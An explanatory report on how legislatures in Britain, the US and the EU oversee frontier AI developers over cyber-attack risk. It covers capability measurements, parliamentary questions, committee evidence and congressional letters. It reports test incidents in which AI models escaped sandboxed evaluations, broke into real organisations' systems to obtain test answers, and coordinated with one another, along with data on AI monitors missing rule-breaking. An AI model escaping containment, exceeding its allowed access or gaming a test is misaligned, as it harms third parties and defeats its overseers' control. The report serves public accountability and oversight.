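# Legislative oversight of frontier AI developers and cyber risk

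## Why legislators began asking about AI and cyber attacks

Legislative oversight is how a parliament or congress finds out what governments and companies are doing and presses them to change it. It is separate from passing laws, though it often leads to new ones. Since late 2025, legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have directed this oversight at the few companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They are worried because the models have become good at breaking into computers, and hardly anyone outside the companies can tell how good, or what goes wrong in testing, until somebody publishes it.

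### How a model helps both sides

Any large program contains mistakes. Most are harmless, but a few let an outsider read data or run commands that should be off limits. Security specialists call such a mistake a vulnerability. To use one, an attacker has to find it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to gain access. A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Once the maker publishes a repair, called a patch, users are in a race to install it before someone attacks them.

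Language models can read and write code, so they can help with every step of an attack. A model can work through more code than any person would have the patience for, guess where something might break, test the guess, and use the result to try again. This work used to require skills that few people had. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had for years depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was changing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast in 2025 that AI would matter most in finding flaws and writing exploits. It also thought that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, which would increase the risk to anyone slow to update their software.

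When the owner of the code runs the same search, it produces a list of flaws to fix. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in April 2026 that this skill could eventually be good for security, according to The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. But repairs take time. A defender has to confirm each reported flaw, write the patch and rely on strangers to get it onto every machine, while an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Horne's colleague David Chismon expected AI to favour attackers for now because ideas for automated defence were too immature to rely on.

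### AISI's measurements

The best public figures on AI's cyber capabilities come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023. It works with the developers' consent and is not a regulator. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave early figures, showing that models went from completing about 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to about half by late 2025.

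A second measure, the time horizon, has had more political influence. AISI takes a set of self-contained hacking tasks and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole set and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

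The horizon of the best available model has grown roughly exponentially. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also covers two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which were well above either trend.

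The curve rests on few models, but leaving out any one of the earlier ones still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months for general software tasks. The top of the scale is much less reliable. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks could barely measure any ability beyond that. AISI also capped how much text each model could process per task, which understates what the models can do. However, the tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI says they can't show how a model would fare against a defended system.

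People who repeated the figure tended to drop these qualifications. In April, Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, without mentioning a task set. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), was more careful in *Artificial intelligence update*, telling Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every five months.

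### The espionage campaign and Mythos Preview

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on organisations. It called this the first publicly reported espionage campaign of its kind. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the campaign had about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that the AI did 80–90% of the intrusion work. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Both the percentage and the attribution were Anthropic's own findings.

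Congress reacted within two weeks. On 26 November three Republican chairmen wrote to Anthropic, Google and a quantum-security firm asking for witnesses at a December hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). They were troubled that a foreign state had done this with a commercial American product whose maker had strong safeguards and had responded quickly. They were equally interested in using AI for defence. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, argued on television that human effort alone could not hold off such attacks.

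On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. It was a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came with its skill at coding, and the company said it had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed that the software industry needed time to prepare for the model, an argument that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, found persuasive. The company therefore limited access to a closed list of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

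Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries were to join. The bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

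AISI tested Mythos Preview independently. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a cyber range, a simulated company network in which the attacker must chain many steps together. The range had 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range, without any new product launch. Neither range had defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper.

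The security technologist Bruce Schneier warned that early claims risked overstating the immediate threat. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays another objection, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a little odd as reassurance, because if another company's model was just as good, restricting Mythos Preview gained less time than Anthropic hoped.

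The release raised questions for legislators about power as well as danger. A private company had chosen who could defend themselves first, and all of its launch partners were headquartered in the United States. European politicians soon pressed for their own access.

### The summer test incidents

The break-ins in July were different because nobody had ordered them. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had got into its systems. Willison noted that the company could not yet say whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the models were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype for hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get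 the test answers.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs, which made up three incidents. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. The models mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. One carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, though it conceded that the line between the two is not sharp.

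AISI also had an incident. On 28 July its security team noticed odd traffic leaving a test and shut the test down within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the incident to AISI's decision to give the agents internet access, which it had not revisited quickly enough as models improved. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several cases had come close to causing it.

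Meta was the last to report an incident, on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quoted Meta as saying that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service, after the same kind of error at Irregular that had affected Anthropic.

None of these incidents involved a criminal or an ordinary customer. In his September statement, Narayan argued that existing good practice "would have almost certainly prevented" them, but he also told Parliament that the organisations affected had all met the cyber-security standards of their jurisdictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that she was taken aback by how long the companies took to notice. Letters from members of Congress began arriving within days.

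### The autumn attacks

On 3 November Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that software makers were by then fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, though experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had paired automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

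The NCSC added that the weaknesses under attack were old and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published, pose a more awkward problem for oversight because anyone can run them and nobody can recall them. Even if legislators won every possible concession from OpenAI and Anthropic, that would not address this part of the problem.

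Newer models also proved more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder range that AISI built in consultation with the NCSC, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July break-in, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers would not get the same performance. The NCSC still addressed its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), to all organisations, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the agency wanted them to revisit their risk assessments.

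### Who knows what

The developers hold the most information because they have the models, including the unreleased ones, and the logs of what the models did. But they have not always read those logs promptly. Records of Anthropic's first incidents went unread from April to late July, and OpenAI learned only afterwards that its models had been using an internal message board to help one another.

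Outside testers can see only what their contracts allow. Irregular ran test environments for both Anthropic and Meta, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that Anthropic's were open to the internet. By August, much of the world's independent checking involved one small non-profit, METR, which produced the software time horizons. It was working on a review of the OpenAI incident and discussing reviews with Anthropic and AISI.

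AISI has closer access to AI models than most outsiders. Developers let it turn off their models' filters, so it can see what the models can do without them, and it can publish its findings. The NCSC, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, monitors attacks on real organisations. The two bodies are in contact, and Pinsent Masons reported that AISI briefed the NCSC the same day it found an incident of its own.

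The American and European counterparts of the NCSC also approach AI chiefly as defenders against attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian federal networks and warns the operators of essential services. ENISA, the European Union's agency, advises and coordinates, and leaves most hands-on work to national authorities. US intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency presumably know most about what foreign states do with these models, but they publish little of it. One exception was a joint alert in June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which said of AI's effect on hacking, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

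### Two lines of accountability

A legislature can get this knowledge in two ways. One is through the minister responsible for an agency. AISI and the NCSC are part of the government, and a minister answers to Parliament for them. In a statement on 7 September, for example, Narayan told both Houses what had gone wrong at AISI, what AISI was changing, and what the government was spending, including £115 million on two programmes, one of them to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. This route can be slow. AISI had published its own account on 4 August, almost five weeks before the statement. In Washington, agency heads and cabinet secretaries answer to the congressional committees that write their laws and approve their budgets.

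Companies can also report directly to the legislature, but often no law requires them to. A developer answers to its owners, its customers and the courts, and to a regulator where one exists, but it has no duty to report regularly to a legislature. Where a statute requires developers to report serious incidents, the reports go to an executive body. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Homeland Security chairmen, who belong to the majority party, requested testimony in their November 2025 letters but did not compel it. Members of the minority cannot call a hearing or compel a witness, as The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out in August.

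American testing rules had the same gap. The White House was discussing a voluntary framework with companies that month, and officials told developers that it would not cover open-weight models. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations, which suggests that the senator did not think such duties existed yet.

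### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political science's distinction between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight fits here. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, uses it to answer the common complaint that the US Congress neglects its duty to oversee federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do, reads their documents and holds routine hearings, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had not neglected oversight but sensibly preferred fire alarms. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on conduct that bothers no one and can still miss the conduct that does, while an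 alarm takes legislators little effort and lets them take credit for helping people who have a real grievance.

McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about agencies that Congress had created and could reorganise, and their scheme of patrols and alarms only partly fits AI companies. The nearest thing to a patrol is AISI's pre-release testing, which examines a model for dangerous abilities before customers can use it, but AISI does this by invitation. McCubbins and Schwartz also assumed that someone the agency had hurt, or a group paid to watch it, would raise the alarm. Such people need to know that something has happened to them, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July did not know that anything had.

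In the summer of 2026, the companies mostly raised the alarm about themselves. The Next Web wrote that no regulator had caught any of the incidents, which is true for the three companies. It also wrote that every incident was "self-disclosed by the company involved", but there were two exceptions. Meta confirmed its incident after the journalist Mann had reported it from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI did.

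The companies' disclosures were connected. Anthropic searched its files because OpenAI had published its disclosure, which came five days after Hugging Face's. OpenAI says its own security team had spotted the activity, so the story might have come out anyway. But Hugging Face's staff had already caught the intruder and begun containing the damage by the time the two companies' teams spoke. If they had missed it, it is unclear how much of the rest Congress would have heard about, or when.

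## Questions to ministers and security agencies

In Britain, formal parliamentary questions go to ministers, not to the agencies under them. An MP who wants to know what AISI has found in a model, or how many attacks the NCSC has counted, has to ask the relevant minister. Civil servants usually draft the answer, and the minister takes responsibility for it. The NCSC is harder to scrutinise than AISI because it is part of GCHQ, and the parliamentary committee that oversees GCHQ does most of its work in private.

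### Written questions

Any MP or peer can table a written question without their party's backing or a slot in the parliamentary timetable. Parliament publishes the question and the answer together. By convention, the Commons expects an answer in about a week and the Lords within ten working days, but there is no penalty for a late answer.

The science department took 7, 13 and 19 days to answer three questions about AI that MPs asked in early 2026. The quickest answer appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on a website that republishes the parliamentary record. It responded to an MP's April question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with "dangerous offensive capabilities". Narayan, then a junior minister, began by saying that the UK wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament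 also shows that he had opened a February answer on the adequacy of AI regulation with the same sentence. The sentence is a fair summary of government policy, but it doesn't address the MP's question about what developers should do before a system is available to use.

The Speaker of the Commons leaves the content of answers to ministers, and nobody else rules on whether an answer is good enough. Ministers may also refuse to answer on grounds of cost or the public interest. An MP who gets an evasive reply can table a narrower question, raise the matter in the chamber, or complain to the Procedure Committee, which monitors late and unsatisfactory answers. The Ministerial Code expects ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation, so a false answer is much riskier for them than an empty one. The safest response to an awkward question is therefore to make true statements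 about a related subject.

### Question 48006

David Reed, the Conservative MP for Exmouth and Exeter East, tabled question 48006 to the Foreign Secretary on 30 November 2026. It was a named-day question, which lets an MP choose the date for the answer. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the official record of the exchange, notes that only the Commons has such questions and that an MP can table at most five a day. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, answered on 3 December.

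Reed wanted to know whether the Foreign Secretary had discussed two things with his American counterparts.

| What Reed asked about | The closest Elmore came to it | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model | Britain "engages regularly" with the United States on AI, including frontier models; AISI has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic | No. Elmore did not mention the pause |
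| Proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds | G7 foreign ministers considered AI safety risks and approaches to governance on 9–10 November | No. Elmore did not mention the proposals or any such power |

Elmore could have answered either half of the question with a plain yes or no. He did not say whether the two governments had talked about the pause at the G7 meeting, though a quick reader might conclude that they had. Much of the rest of his answer was general policy. His sentence on the Prime Minister's four "guardrails" for AI repeats a Downing Street press release from three days earlier almost word for word. He also got AISI's name wrong, calling it an "Institution".

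Elmore told Reed, without being asked, that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, had raised that report with the Prime Minister in the Commons. Both claims could be true if AISI tests most of the leading models but didn't get that one. Reed could reasonably ask next whether AISI had tested the paused model and whether anybody had mentioned the pause at the G7, which would be harder for a minister to evade than his first question.

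### Statements and evidence to committees

Ministers can also make statements, in writing or in person, but the government decides whether and when. MPs can question a minister immediately after a spoken statement, which makes it harder to rely on a prepared answer, but a written statement allows no reply. If a minister stays silent, an MP can ask the Speaker for an urgent question, and if the Speaker agrees, a minister must come to the chamber that day. Some updates depend only on a promise, as when Peter Kyle, then Science Secretary, undertook in 2025 to keep both Houses informed of AISI's work and to put a copy of his letter about it in their libraries.

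Select committees can pursue a question for longer. A committee's chair writes to the minister, sets a deadline (often about two weeks) and usually publishes both letters. No rule obliges the minister to meet the deadline. If the reply is late or lacks detail, the chair can publish a complaint, call the minister to give evidence, or criticise the department in a report. The government is expected to respond to a report within two months. Ministers normally accept an invitation to give evidence. Officials also give evidence, but under government guidance they speak on behalf of their ministers, so a civil servant from AISI isn't free to tell a committee that the minister is wrong.

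On 8 July 2026, the two committees most concerned with AI both questioned ministers. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) lists 43 questions to three ministers, including Narayan, in an inquiry about AI and work. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Liz Kendall, then Science Secretary. *Correspondence from Secretary of State* (2026), from the parliamentary tracking site Beyond the Vote, records that she had already replied to a letter from the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, on subjects that included AI chatbots. Onwurah followed up with a letter on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Beyond the Vote's summary of that letter, *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026), mentions research governance, phone theft and the end of 2G networks, but not frontier models.

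### What the committees got back

Onwurah next wrote to Narayan about AI on 4 September, after he had become AI minister with a seat at Cabinet meetings. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contains four questions about the Hugging Face incident. She asked what it implied for Britain's AI safety framework, and what rules covered reporting such incidents and whether they were adequate. She also asked what the government had discussed with developers about containment and how confident it was in their testing, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or the government was considering new legal requirements. Another four questions concerned Matt Clifford, who was taking a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it in AI. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended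 to publish it.

It is unclear whether Narayan met that deadline. In his statement to both Houses on 7 September, he addressed some of the same issues and argued that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. That argument is only partly relevant to Onwurah's third question, which was how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly, because the existence of good practice doesn't show that anyone was following it.

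On the day of that statement, AISI also faced criticism from another committee. Liam Byrne chairs the business committee, which took on innovation and science that autumn and became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In July it had asked to meet AISI as part of its inquiry. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI eventually proposed fell in the party conference recess, when members were away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", asked for an answer by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan. The dispute concerned a meeting rather than a secret document, and ministers regularly cite AISI as evidence of how closely Britain watches AI.

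Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation, and Narayan replied within a week. Narayan (2026) was "happy to confirm" that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, so Byrne had evidently asked about one. He had instead written an opinion article for The Times, and he enclosed a copy to explain the government's approach. He welcomed the committee's plan for a hearing on AI security and looked forward to meeting Byrne in October.

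This was a better answer than Reed got on the one point of fact, but it was vaguer on policy. Narayan wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which could mean a new law, no new law, or anything in between. This was also about as close as he came to answering Onwurah's fourth question, and he wrote it to the chair of a different committee. Byrne's inquiry was slower but gave him more to use. In November his Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a full report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and twelve days later the Prime Minister appeared before him.

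### The Prime Minister's evidence

The Liaison Committee consists of the chairs of the select committees. It questions the Prime Minister, usually three times a year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*. Prime ministers attend by convention. Each chair brings their own subject, so no subject gets very long. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) contains 107 questions from the session on 23 March 2026, when a dozen members were present and Keir Starmer was the only witness.

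On 30 November, Byrne asked Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, how Britain would improve its defences against AI-enabled attacks and how he viewed AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. According to the transcript Byrne posted that evening, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham replied that a letter from AISI had arrived the day before. He read out two passages and promised to publish the rest that afternoon. The chairs apparently hadn't seen the letter, so they could question him only on what he chose to read.

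AISI's two directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain", but thought AI might become more capable faster than people could learn to supervise it, and that serious harm could follow. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

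The concern behind the letter is recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, uses the term for fully automated AI research, in which each generation of models builds the next without human intervention. Even if AI never fully automated research, faster research would matter for cyber security, because models could become better at attacking computers before anyone had measured the change or built safeguards against it.

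The letter seems to have contained little about hacking that AISI had not already published. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) highlighted AISI's earlier estimates of how quickly AI's cyber abilities were doubling. The figures on AI research were less familiar. *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026), a German blogger's summary, gives several from the companies and from AISI's own tests. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. When AISI used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor another model, it missed 19% of known rule-breaking, and 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. The monitor did worse with more information, which is a problem for any plan to have AI systems monitor each other.

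The blogger also writes that OpenAI noticed the July break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI says its security team had spotted the activity. Chairs who had read the letter beforehand could have asked Burnham which version the government believed.

Burnham gave the committee one new figure on attacks, which was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. That fits the rise the NCSC had described a week earlier, but it is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, which he did not give. His statement would be true if there were 6 reports in November and 5 in the previous six months, or 600 and 500. The count also depends on victims recognising that an attacker used AI and reporting it, and more of them may have been looking for signs of AI after a month of headlines.

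He connected the figure to an attack the week before that had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, and that investigations were continuing.

Burnham then set out four principles, which he wanted the G20 countries to discuss before and during Britain's presidency of the group in 2027:

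- **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good.** Developers build for public benefit and keep powerful models away from bad actors.

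Burnham suggested in person that the outside experts might work inside the companies, but the press release leaves that out. Byrne said that the principles echoed his committee's report, and they do on incident reporting and independent checks. But the report also lists gaps in British law, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to stop them. A principle for discussion at the G20 would not create either power.

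Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its use of AI, and Byrne's second question was whether the companies would really go along with principles like these. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed because even they were becoming worried. According to Downing Street, he had called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Neither Burnham's reply nor Downing Street's account includes a commitment from either man to accept the principles.

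At the session, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He had ordered an investigation into the DWP attack and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. That evening the government published Burnham's two-page letter to the chairs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

The committee deserves only limited credit for these disclosures. Burnham told the chairs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking and thought it right to start the conversation in front of them, and the press release was already prepared. The committee did provide an on-the-record session where someone who had just finished an inquiry on the subject could ask a follow-up question. The same chairs can ask Burnham about the DWP investigation and the Cabinet committee when he returns.

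### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress question departments by letter, since Congress has no close equivalent to the parliamentary written question. Cabinet secretaries aren't members of Congress, and no department owes an individual member an answer by a fixed date. Any member can send a letter, alone or with colleagues, and the signatories choose the deadline.

If a department ignores a letter from Congress, the options for following up depend on who signed it. A committee chair can hold a hearing or issue a subpoena, members who write the budget can use the department's funding to apply pressure, and a senator can hold up its nominees. Members of the minority have fewer options. In 2017 the Justice Department took the position that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no authority of their own to conduct oversight, which leaves departments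 free to treat their letters as ordinary requests. An old statute lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, demand information from agencies, but the courts have never finally settled whether the members can enforce it.

The letters of summer 2026 were mostly about how the administration decides that a model is too dangerous. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline, without a public explanation. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reported that House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. They asked what risk the department had seen, what analysis officials had done before acting, and whether Anthropic's models could do anything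 that rival models could not. They said other developers needed to know any principle that separated Anthropic from OpenAI. They wanted answers by the end of the following week.

The department began easing the restrictions around that deadline and lifted them on 30 June. There is no sign that the letter caused this, since Anthropic's experts were already meeting officials. The letter also does not seem to have produced a public explanation, because five senators were still asking for one in August.

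All five senators were Democrats: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, reproduces their letter of 3 August. It went to six senior officials, including Lutnick, the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and the White House chief of staff. The senators wrote that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had negotiated an end to the restrictions "outside of public view". They also argued that sudden, unexplained restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Their example was Hugging Face, which had turned to a Chinese model while investigating its break-in because American models kept refusing to help.

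The letter contains nine requests. In several, the senators asked what makes a model risky enough to restrict, what legal power the government would use, and how officials distinguish a narrow trick for getting past a model's safeguards from an unacceptable capability. They also asked how a company could contest a decision. The seventh request concerns changes to a model that officials ask for informally, perhaps with an implied threat of export controls, and how the government records those changes. This is probably the hardest part of the process for an outsider to see, because if a company quietly makes the change, there is no decision to appeal.

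In their third and most basic request, the senators asked which agencies and officials evaluate models and make the decisions, and they named seven bodies that might have a role. The group included the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, and it was asking this two months after the government had taken a leading model off the market. Later in the year, two other senators had an obvious official to write to. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence and chair of a White House task force on AI, as one addressee.

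The August letter gave officials 30 days to send an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if needed. CyberScoop reported that none of the recipients immediately responded to its request for comment, but they may have answered the senators later. Departments send their replies to the members who wrote, and those members decide whether to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell an unpublished reply from no reply. In Britain, the reply to question 48006 was poor, but it is public, so readers can judge it for themselves.

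### Questions for the record and audits

After a congressional hearing, members can send the witness further written questions, called questions for the record. The committee normally prints the answers with the transcript. Written questions suit technical subjects, because a member with five minutes at a hearing can't cover much about software testing, and an official can always promise to check a figure and reply later. The committee sets the deadline, often a couple of weeks. Officials' answers usually have to go through their department and the White House budget office first, and can take months. If an answer is inadequate, the member has roughly the same options as after an inadequate reply to a letter. The main limitation is that questions for the record require a hearing, and the majority decides whether to hold one.

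An audit relies less on the department's own account. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and examines how federal agencies spend money and carry out their duties. Some audits are required by law, and most others start with a request from a committee's chair or its senior minority member, which makes audits one of the better tools for the party out of power. GAO decides what to examine, collects documents and interviews officials. It has a legal right to agency records and can go to court if an agency withholds them, though intelligence material is harder to obtain. The agency can comment on a draft before GAO publishes the report. It doesn't have to adopt any recommendations in the report, but it must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what it has done about them.

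GAO used this process in December 2024 to examine federal agencies' first assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. None of the assessments had fully measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. Legislators would have been unlikely to learn this from a letter, because someone had to read all the assessments and compare them with a standard. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to improve its guidance to the agencies.

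But audits are slow. Many take a year or more, and at the pace AISI has measured, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would double twice in that time. An audit of the June restrictions could still be useful, because the Commerce Department's records of who decided what will not go out of date in the same way. GAO could also examine the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's rough counterpart to AISI, and ask what it had learned from testing models. But GAO has no general right to inspect a private developer's files, so members of Congress would have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for their test logs.

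## Written requests to AI companies

An information request is a letter in which legislators ask a company for answers or documents, with no legal penalty for refusing. Any member of Congress can send one. In April 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote alone to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaks of the company's source code and changes to its internal safety policies. A letter like this puts pressure on a company mostly through publicity, and Gottheimer gave his exclusively to Axios, which published *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) the same day.

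### How a request works

The usual letter summarises what is already public, asks numbered questions and sets a deadline, often about two weeks away.

Who signs matters here too, because a committee chair can escalate if a company refuses, and chairs tend to remind companies of this. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Amodei to testify about the Claude Code espionage campaign, it cited Rule X of the House, which sets out each committee's jurisdiction. Chairs can also negotiate. In a 2025 investigation of chatbots and children, the Republican senator Josh Hawley listed the documents he wanted and offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement for anything proprietary, which makes it harder for a company to cite trade secrets as a reason to send nothing (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*,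 2025).

Members of the minority party cannot make that threat, and a company also faces less legal risk in answering them. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie in an investigation conducted under a committee's authority, and a letter from individual members probably doesn't count as such an investigation.

Companies often answer anyway, because they want things from Congress. In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked legislators in Washington to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. A written answer is also much less burdensome than a hearing. Another reason to answer in August 2026 was that Democrats might win control of the House committees in the November elections.

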